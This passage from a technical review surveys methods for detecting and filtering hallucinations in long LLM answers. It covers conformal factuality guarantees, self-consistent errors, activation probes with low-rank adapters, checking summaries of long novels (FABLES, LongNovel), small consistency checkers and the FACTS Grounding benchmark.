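In a typical 50-claim text, the program removes about 11 of the 14 wrong claims, but also about 14 of the 36 correct ones. The edited text also looks more reliable than it is, because the reader no longer sees where the model was unsure. The researchers' software therefore returns the original text and all the scores along with the edited version.

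A claim that 60% of the samples support does not have a 60% chance of being true, so the user needs labelled examples to choose a score threshold. A threshold tuned on biographies worked nearly as well on the science and geography texts, but thresholds for one scoring method often failed with another.

### Conformal factuality

Conformal factuality chooses the threshold so that everything left in an answer is correct with a set probability. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, set the threshold in four steps:

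1. Collect the model's answers to *n* calibration questions, score every claim, and have people label the claims as correct or incorrect.
2. For each answer, find the lowest safe threshold, which lies just above the score of its highest-scoring false claim.
3. Sort these *n* thresholds from low to high and take number ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − *α*)⌉, where *α* is the accepted risk of error and the brackets mean rounding up. Call this value *q*.
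4. In every new answer, delete all claims that score below *q*.

If the calibration examples and the new example are exchangeable, and *α* is at least 1/(*n* + 1), then

P(every remaining claim is correct) ≥ 1 − *α*.

Examples are exchangeable if reordering them does not change their joint probability. Random draws from one stable pool of questions meet this condition. A threshold calibrated on biographies has no such guarantee when applied to legal memos.

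With 50 calibration answers and *α* = 0.2, *q* is the 41st lowest of their thresholds. The new answer's lowest safe threshold is unknown, but under exchangeability it is equally likely to take any of the 51 places in the combined ranking. The chance that *q* is high enough is therefore at least 41/51, or 80.4%. This guarantee holds even if the scores are poor, but the program then has to delete more.

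The probability is also an average over questions and calibration sets, so it can be wrong for a particular subject. In *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models*, Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues (2026) calibrated one threshold for eight subjects, aiming for 80% of answers to have no remaining errors. For Gemma 3 12B, the average was 80%, but the share was 65% for artworks and 88% for films. Adjusting the threshold to each prompt brought all eight subjects to between 78% and 81%, without deleting more text overall.

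The guarantee can fail when exchangeability doesn't hold. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) calibrated thresholds on GPT-4's claims and applied them to answers from Qwen3-4B. Factuality could fall below the target, most clearly on mathematics. It also dropped sharply when they replaced some correct claims with plausible false ones. Adding false claims to the calibration data brought factuality back to the target but left many more answers empty. Their scores came from comparing claims with a reference text or asking a model to rate them, but the same calibration step applies to scores from repeated answers.

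### How much text survives

An empty answer counts as correct under the guarantee, so the probability is hard to interpret without knowing how much of the text remains. In Mohri and Hashimoto's tests, only about a quarter of GPT-4's biographies were initially free of errors. Raising that share to 80% required deleting about half the claims. On questions from Google users, raising the share of error-free answers by 15 percentage points required deleting about a quarter of the claims.

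The losses were much larger in the tests by Rubashevskii and colleagues. With one threshold for all subjects, filtering to the 80% target removed between 79% and 90% of the claims, depending on the subject and model. An average answer kept about four claims, and the filtering removed roughly four-fifths of the correct claims. The models were smaller, and the scores came from word probabilities within a single answer, so repeated sampling might have preserved more.

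The target is harder to meet in longer texts, because a single false claim is enough to fail. If errors are independent, an 80% chance that all *k* remaining claims are correct requires each to be correct with probability 0.8^(1/*k*), which is 95.6% for five claims, 99.1% for 25 and 99.9% for 200. Few scoring methods could pick out 200 claims that reliable, so the program would have to cut a long report down to a handful of statements.

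A weaker guarantee may suit long documents better. Mohri and Hashimoto also prove a version in which, with probability 1 − *α*, at least a chosen share of the remaining claims, such as 90%, is correct. They found little benefit from it, but the answers they tested were much shorter than a report.

Deletion can also damage a text's argument. If the program removes the third step of a calculation, the fourth may be true but no longer follow from the steps that remain. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) therefore requires the remaining claims to be coherent as well as factual. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) applies the filter to answers that draw on several rounds of search. Here again, a stricter target tends to leave fewer claims or none.

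### Errors that the model repeats

All these methods fail when a model gives the same wrong answer every time, for example because it has learned a common misconception. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call an error self-consistent if the model's most likely answer is wrong and 15 random samples all have the same meaning as that answer.

In tests of four models on short science and trivia questions, semantic entropy had an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied between samples, but only 0.36 to 0.54 on errors the model repeated consistently. The low scores follow almost directly from the definition. When all the samples give the same wrong answer, the entropy is zero, so that answer cannot be ranked as more suspect than a correct one.

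Across nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, the larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. Repeated sampling may therefore catch a smaller share of the errors that stronger models make, though the models tested were all from 2024 and the questions had short answers.

Self-consistent errors also weaken conformal factuality. If a false claim has the highest possible score, the only safe threshold for that answer deletes every claim. If more than about 20% of the calibration answers contain such a claim, the program can meet an 80% guarantee only by returning empty texts.

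A second model can help, because different models tend to repeat different errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Tan and colleagues ran the first model's answer through a second model and trained a classifier on the internal states of both. This improved detection of self-consistent errors for all four models.

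## Reading a model's internal activations as it writes

A probe reads a model's activations as the model writes, so it needs only one answer and may detect an error that the model would repeat in every answer. Obeso and colleagues trained probes on long answers, then ran the same detectors on short and long text to measure how much accuracy each one lost.

### Labelling names, dates and citations

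The training data had to show which words in a long answer were wrong. The researchers built it in four steps:

1. They took the 2,280 LongFact prompts and wrote a set ten times as large, LongFact++. It contains questions on specialised topics, biographies, court cases and requests for cited references.
2. The model under study answered each prompt in up to 2,048 tokens, with LongFact's usual request for detail.
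3. Claude Sonnet 4 picked out the entities in each answer, mainly people, organisations, places, dates, quantities and citations, and searched the web to check them.
4. Claude labelled each entity as supported, not supported or impossible to verify. The researchers counted the last two groups as hallucinations.

Entities suit this purpose because they are short, with a median of five tokens, and each label applies to exact words in the text, whereas a rewritten atomic claim no longer matches particular words. A program discarded any label Claude gave to a phrase that did not appear in the answer. Claude's instructions also required an entity to be right in its context, so a real date attached to the wrong event should count as a hallucination.

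### From activations to a score

A language model processes each token through a stack of layers. The probe reads **h**ᵢ, the list of numbers for token *i* at a layer about 95% of the way through the stack, and calculates

*p*ᵢ = σ(**w** · **h**ᵢ + *b*), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)).

It multiplies each number by a learned weight in **w**, then adds up the results and a constant *b*. The sigmoid function σ turns the total into a score between 0 and 1. For example, a total of 2 gives 0.88, and a total of −2 gives 0.12. An entity's score is the highest score among its tokens.

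Training also uses the highest token score in each phrase, because often only part of a labelled phrase is wrong. In "born in 2002", the error may be only in the last two digits. Suppose the tokens "born", "in", "20" and "02" score 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9. The usual penalty for a token in a hallucinated phrase is −ln *p*, which averages 1.58 over the four tokens. Training on that average would push the probe to flag "born" and "in", which also appear in countless true sentences. The penalty on the highest score alone is only 0.11. If the phrase is correct, training on the highest score forces every token to score low.

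The full training loss combines both penalties:

*L* = (1 − ω) Σᵢ *a*ᵢ BCE(*y*ᵢ, *p*ᵢ) + ω Σₛ BCE(*y*ₛ, max *p*ᵢ), with the maximum over the tokens in entity *s*.

BCE (binary cross-entropy) is −ln *p* when the label *y* is 1 (a hallucination) and −ln(1 − *p*) when *y* is 0. The weight *a*ᵢ is 10 for tokens inside entities and 1 elsewhere, because most tokens are outside entities. During training, ω rises from 0 to 1, so the probe learns from every token at first and later only from the highest-scoring token in each entity.

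### What low-rank adapters add

A linear probe can use only information that a weighted sum can extract from the activations. Low-rank adapters change the activations themselves. In each layer before the probe, they add a correction *BA* to a weight matrix *W*, and training changes only the two thin matrices *B* and *A*. If *W* has 4,096 rows and columns and the rank (the width of *B*) is 16, the correction has about 131,000 trainable numbers, compared with 16.8 million in *W*.

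The adapters also change what the model writes. Obeso and colleagues measured this on Llama-3.1-8B by giving the model a general knowledge exam (MMLU) and by having GPT-4.1 choose between answers from the altered and original models.

| Probe | AUC on long answers | Preferred to the original model | Exam score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.854 | 50% (same model) | 70.9% |
| With adapters, no restraint | 0.894 | 35.9% | 63.4% |
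| With adapters, restrained | 0.890 | 52.8% | 71.2% |

The restraint penalises differences between the two models' word probabilities (their KL divergence). It preserves writing quality with almost no loss of accuracy. The study's main comparison used a weaker restraint, and GPT-4.1 preferred the altered model only 34% of the time. A practical system should therefore use the stronger one.

Vijayvargiya and Lokesh give more direct evidence that adapters make hallucinations easier to detect. On tool calls by Qwen3-4B, a linear probe on the original activations had an AUC of 0.782, which fell to 0.616 on unfamiliar tasks. The same kind of probe on the adapted activations reached 0.944, and 0.915 on unfamiliar tasks. A small non-linear network on the original activations reached only 0.808 and 0.678, although *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) recommends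 non-linear probes for detecting entities. Adapters do not always transfer well, however. On a second model, the AUC of the full adapter-based detector fell from 0.926 to 0.649 on unfamiliar tasks.

### The same detectors on short and long answers

The table gives AUC for Llama-3.1-8B. The short answers come from TriviaQA, the long ones from LongFact, and the medical ones from HealthBench, which the researchers kept out of training.

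| Detector | Trivia | Long answers | Long medical answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity of each token | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| Entropy of each token | 0.94 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Linear probe | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Probe with adapters | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.90 |

Token entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. To apply semantic entropy to long text, the researchers cut the answer off just before each entity, sampled ten short continuations and measured how much their meanings differed.

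Token entropy beat the linear probe on trivia but did far worse than it on long answers, so a probe may be unnecessary for short questions. Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, also found that simple measures of output confidence beat linear probes in every model they tested above 410 million parameters, up to their largest at 7 billion.

The differences are larger at a fixed 10% false positive rate. Semantic entropy detects 75% of the hallucinated trivia answers but only 27% of the hallucinated entities in long answers, while the best probe detects 91% and 68%, respectively. For Llama-3.3-70B, the best probe detects 95% and 72%.

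Asking the model directly works even less well on long text. Obeso and colleagues showed the two Llama models sentences from their own answers and asked whether each contained a hallucination. AUC was 0.81 to 0.89 on trivia and 0.58 to 0.68 on long answers. Training the models for this task barely helped.

Differences between the tests other than length explain part of the drop. The trivia test includes only questions that the model got right all five times or wrong all five times, which removes the borderline cases. Its labels come from known answers, while the labels for long text come from web searches. The ranking of detectors within the long test is therefore more reliable than the exact size of each drop.

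*Max-pooling Network Revisited* (Fujikawa and Sato, 2026) found a larger drop when detectors judged whole answers. It used LongFact++ answers with a median length of about 740 tokens and called an answer hallucinated if at least 10% of its checked entities lacked support. These are the AUCs for Llama-3.3-70B.

| Detector | Trivia | Long answers |
|---|---|---|
| Probe trained to predict semantic entropy | 0.87 | 0.53 |
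| Probe on the last token | 0.93 | 0.63 |
| Average of features over all tokens | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| Maximum of each feature over all tokens | 0.94 | 0.74 |

A probe on the last token can miss an error hundreds of tokens earlier, so combining information from the whole answer helps. The 10% cutoff for unsupported entities makes the long test harder, because answers with 9% and 11% get opposite labels. Even the better detectors don't show the reader which entity is wrong.

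### Training on short answers is not enough

Obeso and colleagues used linear probes on Llama-3.1-8B to test whether training on trivia answers, which are easy to label, also works for long text. On long answers, probes trained on trivia scored about 0.10 AUC lower than probes trained on long answers, however many training examples they had. On trivia, probes trained on long answers came within 0.05 AUC of those trained on trivia. Long answers are probably better training data because they contain many kinds of entity in varied contexts, while each trivia answer contributes a single labelled phrase.

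Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026), in *Grounding Probes*, found a similar limit for answers based on supplied documents. Probes trained on at least 100,000 question-answering examples without documents had an AUC of 0.64 to 0.72, while those trained on 15,090 examples in the same format as the test reached 0.88 to 0.89. The two groups of probes also differed in other ways, but a closer comparison still left a gap of 0.08 to 0.21.

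Labelling long answers is expensive, but researchers can reuse the labelled answers to train probes for other models. Obeso and colleagues found that a probe for Mistral-Small-24B did about as well when trained on Llama-3.1-8B's answers as on Mistral's own, with AUCs differing by no more than 0.02.

### What the labels miss

To test Claude's labels, Obeso and colleagues inserted 904 errors into rephrased Wikipedia text. Claude found 729 of them (80.6% recall) but also labelled 15.8% of the correct entities as hallucinated. In a separate check of 50 entities from real answers, a person agreed with 84% of Claude's labels.

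Claude missed the other 175 planted errors because it never marked them as entities, not because it mistook them for facts. The probe tests score only marked entities, so the 72% recall for Llama-3.3-70B is a share of the errors that Claude marked. The tests do not show how many of the other errors the probe would catch.

False positives in Claude's labels may inflate the probes' scores. Suppose Claude marks 100 entities in an answer, 20 of them false. At the measured false-positive rate, it would label about 33 as hallucinated, including 13 correct ones. A probe trained on such labels may learn to flag true but obscure details that a search can't confirm, and that would raise its test score because the test labels come from the same process. The uncertainty-based methods weren't trained on Claude's labels, so some of the probes' lead may come from imitating Claude's mistakes.

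The method also does not directly target false relations between real things. Claude sometimes labels a whole phrase, such as "elected to the National Academy of Sciences in 1946", which gives the probe some examples of these errors to learn from. *Halluverse-M^3* (2026) tested current models as detectors and found wrong entities easiest to detect, false relations harder, and errors that fill a whole sentence hardest, in every language tested. Recall on false relations may therefore be well below 72%.

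### Stopping an answer

A probe can score each token during generation, so a program can stop an answer when any token scores above a threshold and replace the answer with "I don't know". Obeso and colleagues tried this with a threshold of 0.5 on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. These are their results for Llama-3.3-70B, converted from percentages to counts per 1,000 questions.

| | Without the probe | With the probe |
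|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 212 | 96 |
| Wrong answers | 549 | 95 |
| No answer | 239 | 809 |

The probe prevents 83% of the wrong answers but also removes 55% of the correct ones. Across the five models in the study, this loss ranges from 46% to 71%. That may be acceptable if a wrong answer does far more harm than no answer, but the researchers consider it impractical for ordinary use. The loss would be worse for long answers, because one false alarm would discard the whole text.

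### Correcting an answer in progress

Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, use probes to prompt corrections instead. Their system runs on Gemma-3-12B, whose answers contained about 63 checkable claims each. One probe finds where each claim begins and ends, and another estimates whether it is false. When the second probe flags a claim, the model decides in a separate conversation whether to keep, retract or correct it. The system can then insert the result into the answer before the model continues. The researchers also trained the model to make better corrections, using further probes to reward good ones.

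In validation, where Gemini 2.5 Pro had marked the boundaries of each claim, the second probe had an AUC of 0.94. In live use, it relied on the first probe's boundaries and the newly trained model's activations. Under these conditions, 85% of the claims it flagged were hallucinations, but it caught only 56% of all hallucinations. Out of 100 hallucinations, the system corrected about 12, retracted 20, mishandled 24 and missed 44.

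Hallucinations nevertheless fell by 58% overall, mostly through an indirect effect. Training alone accounted for 10 percentage points, and the corrections themselves for 13. The other 35 came from the model making fewer errors in the rest of an answer once that answer contained corrections. The model also made slightly fewer claims, 59 per answer instead of 64. Gemini labelled the training data and graded the results, so any errors it makes consistently would affect both.

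Changing the activations directly is a less promising way to correct errors. Roy and colleagues tried to correct hallucinations by shifting the activations along the direction their probe had learned, but this failed in all seven models they tested.

### Reading text that another model wrote

Users of commercial models usually can't see the activations, but they can give the finished text to an open model and probe that model's activations instead. Obeso and colleagues found that this typically lowered AUC by only 0.02 to 0.04 among their five models, though it requires running the text through the second model.

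Rathmayr and colleagues designed their probe to check answers written by other models. An open "observer" model reads the source documents, the question and the answer, and a linear classifier uses the observer's average activations over the answer to predict whether the documents support it. Across answers by six models, AUC was 0.88 to 0.89, depending on the observer. With the best observer, it was 0.81 on answers by GPT-4, whose activations nobody outside OpenAI can inspect. When the researchers instead asked the observers to say whether the documents supported the answers, AUC was only 0.42 to 0.73, though they tried just one prompt.

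The classifier gives one score per answer. It was weakest on summaries, at 0.77 to 0.84. The longest test input filled about two-thirds of a 4,096-token limit, so the results do not cover novels or long reports.

Marking exactly where an error starts is harder. Gupta and Buscaldi (2026), in *External Observers May See More Clearly*, trained classifiers to label each token as the start of a hallucination, its continuation or neither. Using an outside model to find the start could work as well as or better than using the writing model's own activations, even when the outside model was smaller. But in tests on a model's own text, the most precise classifier found only 23% of the starts, and 54% of the starts it marked were correct. The models were small, with 1 to 7 billion parameters.

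Finding the exact boundaries of a hallucination is difficult partly because people disagree about them too. Belikova and Rykov compared each human annotator's marks with the majority view of the others. Agreement was 0.29 on a measure that requires identical boundaries and 0.65 on one that counts shared characters.

### Whole claims and chains of reasoning

Some newer detectors assess whole claims, which can include relations between entities. The Persian medical model in *Gaokerena* (2026) uses an "uncertainty head", a small network that takes the model's attention patterns and word probabilities as input. A program extracts each claim and matches it to the corresponding tokens, and the head estimates whether the claim is true. Training ignores tokens outside claims, such as headings and punctuation.

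Reasoning errors may not involve a wrong name or date. The probes with adapters from Obeso and colleagues still identified wrong solutions to mathematics problems with an AUC of about 0.88, though they had not been trained on mathematics. Min, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, trained separate small models to mark the faulty tokens in such solutions. On one set of problems, training raised the F1 score of a model with 0.6 billion parameters from 10% to 64%, compared with 55% for QwQ-32B, a much larger reasoning model. However, the small model wrongly flagged about 5% of the tokens in correct solutions, compared with 0.2% for QwQ-32B.

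*Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) combines judgments on individual steps into a running estimate of whether the reasoning so far has gone wrong. A similar estimate might help with reports whose later sections build on earlier ones, but less with the many independent facts those reports also contain.

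## Checking summaries of novels and other long sources

Anyone who has the source can check a summary against it, without sampling several answers from the model or having access to its activations. But the source may be a long novel, court judgment or patient record, and the sentence that confirms or refutes a claim could be anywhere in it. Some claims can't be settled by any single sentence and have to be checked against the source as a whole.

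### Readers who already knew the books

For *FABLES*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024) recruited 14 people who had already read the novels, to avoid paying anyone to read whole books. The 26 novels averaged 121,000 tokens and were published in 2023 and 2024, so the models were unlikely to have seen them in training. Five models summarised the books, and GPT-4 split the summaries into 3,158 claims. The readers labelled each claim and quoted evidence from the book. Labelling the five summaries of one book still took about 11 hours and cost $200, or $40 per summary.

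The readers rated 91% of the claims in Claude 3 Opus's summaries as faithful, compared with 69% to 78% for the other models. Half of the 205 unfaithful claims the team analysed required indirect reasoning to refute. For example, one summary included the false claim that a woman called Patricia confronts June for selling her daughter's manuscript. No passage directly contradicts this, so a reader has to know the rest of the story to reject it.

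Human labels of hallucinations in summaries of long books are still rare. Of the six benchmarks *LongNovel* compares, only *FABLES* has them for books of about 100,000 tokens.

### Building a larger test with models

*LongNovel*, published in August 2026, uses models for much of this work. Its sources come from 29 Chinese novels and a collection of English book chapters, and are about 16,000, 32,000, 64,000 or 100,000 tokens long. The test set has 600 summaries, 200 at each of the two shorter lengths and 100 at each of the two longer ones. Half the summaries at each length contain hallucinations.

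Most of the sound summaries began as human-written summaries of single chapters, which Gemini 3 Pro combined and shortened to 900 to 1,500 words. Judging from the published counts, 156 of the 300 hallucinated summaries contain errors that a model planted in a human-written summary. The other 144 contain errors that GLM-4-9B, Qwen3-32B or GPT-4o made on their own. Two models scored these summaries, and a third made the final decision. Two researchers then validated 204 of the 600 summaries against the sources, so many of the labels depend heavily on models.

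The benchmark distinguishes eight types of error.

| Type | What the summary gets wrong |
|---|---|
| Entity | A person, place or organisation (Robert Ferrars instead of Edward) |
| Number | A quantity, age or sum (26,000 exam candidates instead of 20,600) |
| Relation | A family or professional tie between characters |
| Logical inversion | The direction of a statement (a wife urges generosity when she in fact argues against it) |
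| Event | What happens in a real scene (Tess wakes a sleepwalker whom she in fact lets sleep) |
| Fabrication | An action or thought that is not in the book |
| Time | The order of events |
| Cause | Why something happened |

GPT-5.2 correctly pointed out 83% of the number errors but only 36% of the time errors. MontageLie's reordered stories exposed the same weakness in other checkers.

Even a wrong number can be hard to catch in a long book. One summary said that an emperor sent 70,000 troops to put down a rebellion. In the novel he leads 40,000, and the 70,000 have already left for a different war. A search for "70,000 troops" would seem to confirm the claim because that number is in the source. DeepSeek-v4-flash gave this summary the highest possible score.

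In another summary, a character called Su Qin kneels before his master's grave for three thousand years. In the novel, an unnamed narrator does this in an early chapter, and Su Qin appears only much later. To find the error, a checker has to work out that the narrator and Su Qin are different people.

### Accuracy from 16,000 to 100,000 tokens

Each detector read the whole source and the summary, then gave the summary a score from 0 to 5. A score below 3 counted as detecting a hallucination. The table gives balanced accuracy.

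| Detector | 16k | 32k | 64k | 100k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.755 | 0.665 | 0.680 | 0.670 |
| DeepSeek-v3 | 0.755 | 0.735 | 0.680 | 0.670 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.785 | 0.770 | 0.810 | 0.740 |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 0.785 | 0.810 | 0.830 | 0.830 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.590 | 0.575 | 0.597 | 0.580 |
| Qwen3-32B, fine-tuned | 0.775 | 0.795 | 0.750 | 0.720 |

The paper reports that both commercial and open models tend to do worse as length increases. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-v3 fit this trend, but DeepSeek-v4-flash improved, Qwen3-32B hardly changed, and GPT-5.2 did better at 64,000 tokens than at 16,000.

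The results are also imprecise, because there are only 100 summaries at each of the longer lengths. At 100,000 tokens, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.58 to 0.76 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 0.65 to 0.82 for GPT-5.2 and from 0.75 to 0.90 for DeepSeek-v4-flash. GPT-5.2's drop from 0.785 to 0.740 could easily be chance. Longer sources also have longer summaries, so even a real decline could come from having more statements to check.

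Balanced accuracy fell for both DeepSeek-v3 and GPT-5.2 on longer books, but their errors changed in different ways. DeepSeek-v3 caught 58% of the hallucinated summaries at 16,000 tokens and only 36% at 100,000, while its false positive rate fell from 7% to 2%. GPT-5.2 caught almost the same share at both lengths (77% and 78%), but its false positive rate rose from 20% to 30%. With a longer book, an editor who relied on DeepSeek-v3 would miss more errors, while one who relied on GPT-5.2 would waste more time on accurate summaries.

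The order of the source and summary in the prompt can affect scores more than the length of the book. All the scores in the table come from prompts that put the summary after the source. With the summary first, Claude Sonnet 4.5's score at 64,000 tokens fell from 0.680 to 0.400, while GPT-5.2's fell only from 0.810 to 0.780. (Scores can fall below 0.5 because an answer without a valid verdict counts as wrong.) Most of the other models also did better with the summary last, and putting it there takes no extra work.

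Fine-tuning raised Qwen3-32B's score from 0.580 to 0.720 on sources of 100,000 tokens, although its training examples had sources of only about 16,000 and 32,000 tokens. The share of hallucinated summaries it caught rose from 32% to 50%, and the share of accurate summaries it wrongly flagged fell from 16% to 6%. Qwen3-8B, a quarter of the size, reached 0.760 with the same training.

Some of this gain may come from learning what planted errors look like. At 16,000 tokens, training only on model-written summaries without planted errors raised Qwen3-32B's score from 0.590 to 0.605. Adding planted errors raised it to 0.775, but the test set contains errors planted in the same way. At 100,000 tokens, training without planted errors was enough to reach 0.680, which is more encouraging for real use.

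### Reading the whole source or retrieving passages

A checker can read the whole source at once, as in these tests, or it can retrieve a few passages for each sentence of the summary. Retrieval is the only choice for small checkers whose input limit is shorter than the source. Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025), in *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, use a typical version:

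1. For each summary sentence *s*ⱼ, find the *K* source sentences that are closest to it in meaning.
2. Add the *w* sentences before and after each of them, which gives *K* passages *d*ⱼ₁ to *d*ⱼ_K.
3. Have a checker *M* score how well each passage supports the sentence, and keep the best score.
4. Average the results over all *m* sentences of the summary.

As formulas, these steps are

score(*s*ⱼ) = max *M*(*s*ⱼ, *d*ⱼₖ), taking the maximum over *k* = 1 to *K*

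score(summary) = (1/*m*) Σⱼ score(*s*ⱼ).

If three passages support a sentence with scores of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.4, the sentence gets the highest score, 0.9. Taking the maximum works when one passage is enough to confirm a sentence, but not when the evidence is split between two chapters. Averaging the sentence scores to rate the whole summary can hide an error, because one completely false sentence in a summary of 40 lowers the average by at most 0.025.

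Kim and colleagues compared the two approaches on 723 claims from seven novels. Claude 3 Opus did better with the whole book than a checker did with five passages from a keyword search. The readers' own quotations worked worse than either, probably because they were too short to make sense out of context. But even the best checker had an F1 score of only 58.2 out of 100 on unfaithful claims, and it was expensive, because checking each of the 24 claims in a typical summary against a book of 121,000 tokens means reading 2.9 million tokens.

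*LongNovel* tested a more elaborate form of retrieval. It splits the summary into pieces of about 75 characters, without breaking up sentences, and matches each piece to part of the book. Matches can only move forward through the book, because summaries usually follow the order of the plot. If a piece fails the check against its matched part, the model checks it again against the whole source. The summary fails if any piece fails both checks.

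These are the results at 64,000 tokens.

| Detector | Hallucinated summaries caught | Sound summaries accepted | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3, whole source | 38% | 98% | 0.680 |
| DeepSeek-v3, retrieval | 86% | 16% | 0.510 |
| GPT-5.2, whole source | 80% | 82% | 0.810 |
| GPT-5.2, retrieval | 86% | 80% | 0.830 |

Retrieval made DeepSeek-v3 reject nearly everything. Missing evidence is unlikely to be the main reason, since the matched part could cover up to two-thirds of the book and every failed piece was checked again. The researchers attribute the rejections to the number of judgements. Suppose a sound summary has 40 pieces, all of which must pass, and each has an independent 4.5% chance of being wrongly failed after both checks. The model will accept only 0.955⁴⁰, or 16%, of such summaries. At an error rate of 0.6% per piece, it will accept 79%. A difference of about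 four percentage points per piece is enough to explain the gap between the two models.

DeepSeek-v3's accuracy rose steadily as the pieces grew from 50 to 150 characters, which meant fewer judgements. GPT-5.2 did best with pieces of 75 to 100 characters. Its gain from retrieval at 64,000 tokens was two summaries in 100, which could be chance. With 40 pieces and an average of about 37,000 tokens per call, checking one sound summary would take roughly 1.5 million tokens, compared with about 64,000 for a single reading. For a model that can read the whole book at once, a single reading is the better starting point.

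### When the human label is too lenient

The standard definition is that one unsupported sentence makes a summary unfaithful, but people who label whole summaries do not always apply it. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, had five open models judge each sentence of the summaries in four benchmarks, then tested whether the average of the verdicts or the strict rule better matched the human label for the whole summary. The average matched better for all five models on two benchmarks and for three of the five on the other two.

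The comparison is indirect, because a model's false alarms hurt the strict rule more than the average. A manual check gives stronger evidence. The researchers looked at summaries that people had labelled faithful even though each of the five models had flagged at least one sentence as unsupported. These made up 2% to 40% of the summaries labelled faithful, depending on the benchmark. Of the 78 sentences in a sample that all five models had flagged, a reviewer confirmed 61 as real errors.

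If a detector finds an error that the annotators missed, the finding counts as a false alarm. A detector that averages over sentences can look better simply because it is lenient in the same way as the annotators. The summaries in these benchmarks averaged only two to eight sentences, and an annotator checking 1,500 words has many more chances to overlook something.

### Small checkers and changes of wording

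A checker should give the same verdict when the wording changes but the meaning doesn't. Mujahid and colleagues tested this on six small checkers, using 711 human-written summaries of science fiction stories, European court judgments and computer science papers. The sources averaged between 6,000 and 15,000 tokens. GPT-4o rewrote each summary in seven ways, for example by paraphrasing it or replacing words with synonyms. The rewrites affected the checkers' scores most for the court judgments.

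| Checker | Original | Paraphrased | Simplified | Shortened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| SummaC-Conv | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| SummaC-ZS | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.32 |
| BARTScore | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| UniEval | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| MiniCheck | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.84 |

With a threshold of 0.5, AlignScore would accept the average court summary and reject its paraphrase. An automatic check found that only 0.4% of the paraphrased sentences contradicted the original, so changes in meaning can't explain the drop in score. MiniCheck, whose developers found little benefit in splitting sentences, was the most stable.

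All six checkers also gave lower scores to court summaries rewritten with "logically equivalent" negations, and MiniCheck's average fell from 0.84 to 0.40. This result is much less reliable because many of the rewrites changed the meaning. One original said that certain neural networks learn from observations of fluid dynamics, and the rewrite said that they do not. The automatic check found contradictions in 54% to 68% of the negated sentences, so the lower scores were often right.

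Wider passages usually raised the scores. When *w* went from 0 to 2, AlignScore's average on the court summaries rose from 0.36 to 0.64. MiniCheck's rose from 0.47 to 0.60, and it reached 0.84 when MiniCheck was given the whole judgment. Experts wrote these summaries, so the higher scores are probably more accurate. But the study had no human labels for errors, so it can't show whether wider passages also make false sentences look better supported.

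The checkers were also weak at judging sentences that summarise a large part of the source. In the stories and court judgments, most checkers gave lower scores to sentences that resembled many parts of the source than to sentences about one specific detail. A good summary of a long book needs these broader sentences.

### A small checker that reads long documents

*Fast and Faithful* extends the input limit of a small encoder model instead of retrieving passages. The model reads up to 32,000 tokens and marks each token of an answer as supported or hallucinated. Encoders usually learn by guessing hidden words, and nearby words are often enough for a good guess, so ordinary training on long texts teaches them to ignore distant words. The researchers therefore hid words in the second half of a text that also appeared in the first half, so that the model had to use the earlier text to guess them.

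The long-context encoder was tested on 337 answers about stories, articles and government reports of 8,000 to 24,000 tokens. A model had planted errors in about half of the answers. The encoder had a recall of 0.55, compared with 0.06 for a detector limited to 8,000 tokens, which had to cut off part of the source in 95% of cases. The published scores imply that about 46% of the encoder's flags were right.

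The result is strong evidence against truncating documents, but the comparison did not include retrieval. The encoder may also miss evidence that is in its input. In a separate test, it reliably used information up to about 2,000 tokens away but performed poorly beyond 4,000.

Its main advantage is speed. It checks 24,000 tokens in 63 milliseconds, or in 47 if it stops at the sixteenth of its 22 layers, which preserves 97% of its F1 score on whole answers. On short documents, its F1 score for individual tokens was 0.53, compared with 0.62 for an existing detector with an 8,000-token limit. A service that handles both short and long documents might therefore do best with a separate checker for each.

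### FACTS Grounding and its judges

Companies also use automatic checkers to rank their models. Google DeepMind's FACTS Grounding (2024) has 1,719 examples, each asking for a long answer based on a supplied document of up to 32,000 tokens. Judge models check the answer against the document and fail it if any claim is unsupported. They also fail answers that are too vague to help the user, so a model can't raise its score by saying very little.

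The best score in December 2024 was 83.6%. A year later, *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) kept the same prompts but replaced the judges with Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5. Gemini 2.5 Pro now led with 74.2%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Flash (69.9%), GPT-5 (69.6%) and Gemini 3 Pro (69.0%). Claude Opus 4.5 scored 62.1% and GPT-5.1 50.0%. The judges' instructions had also changed, so the lower top score does not mean that models got worse.

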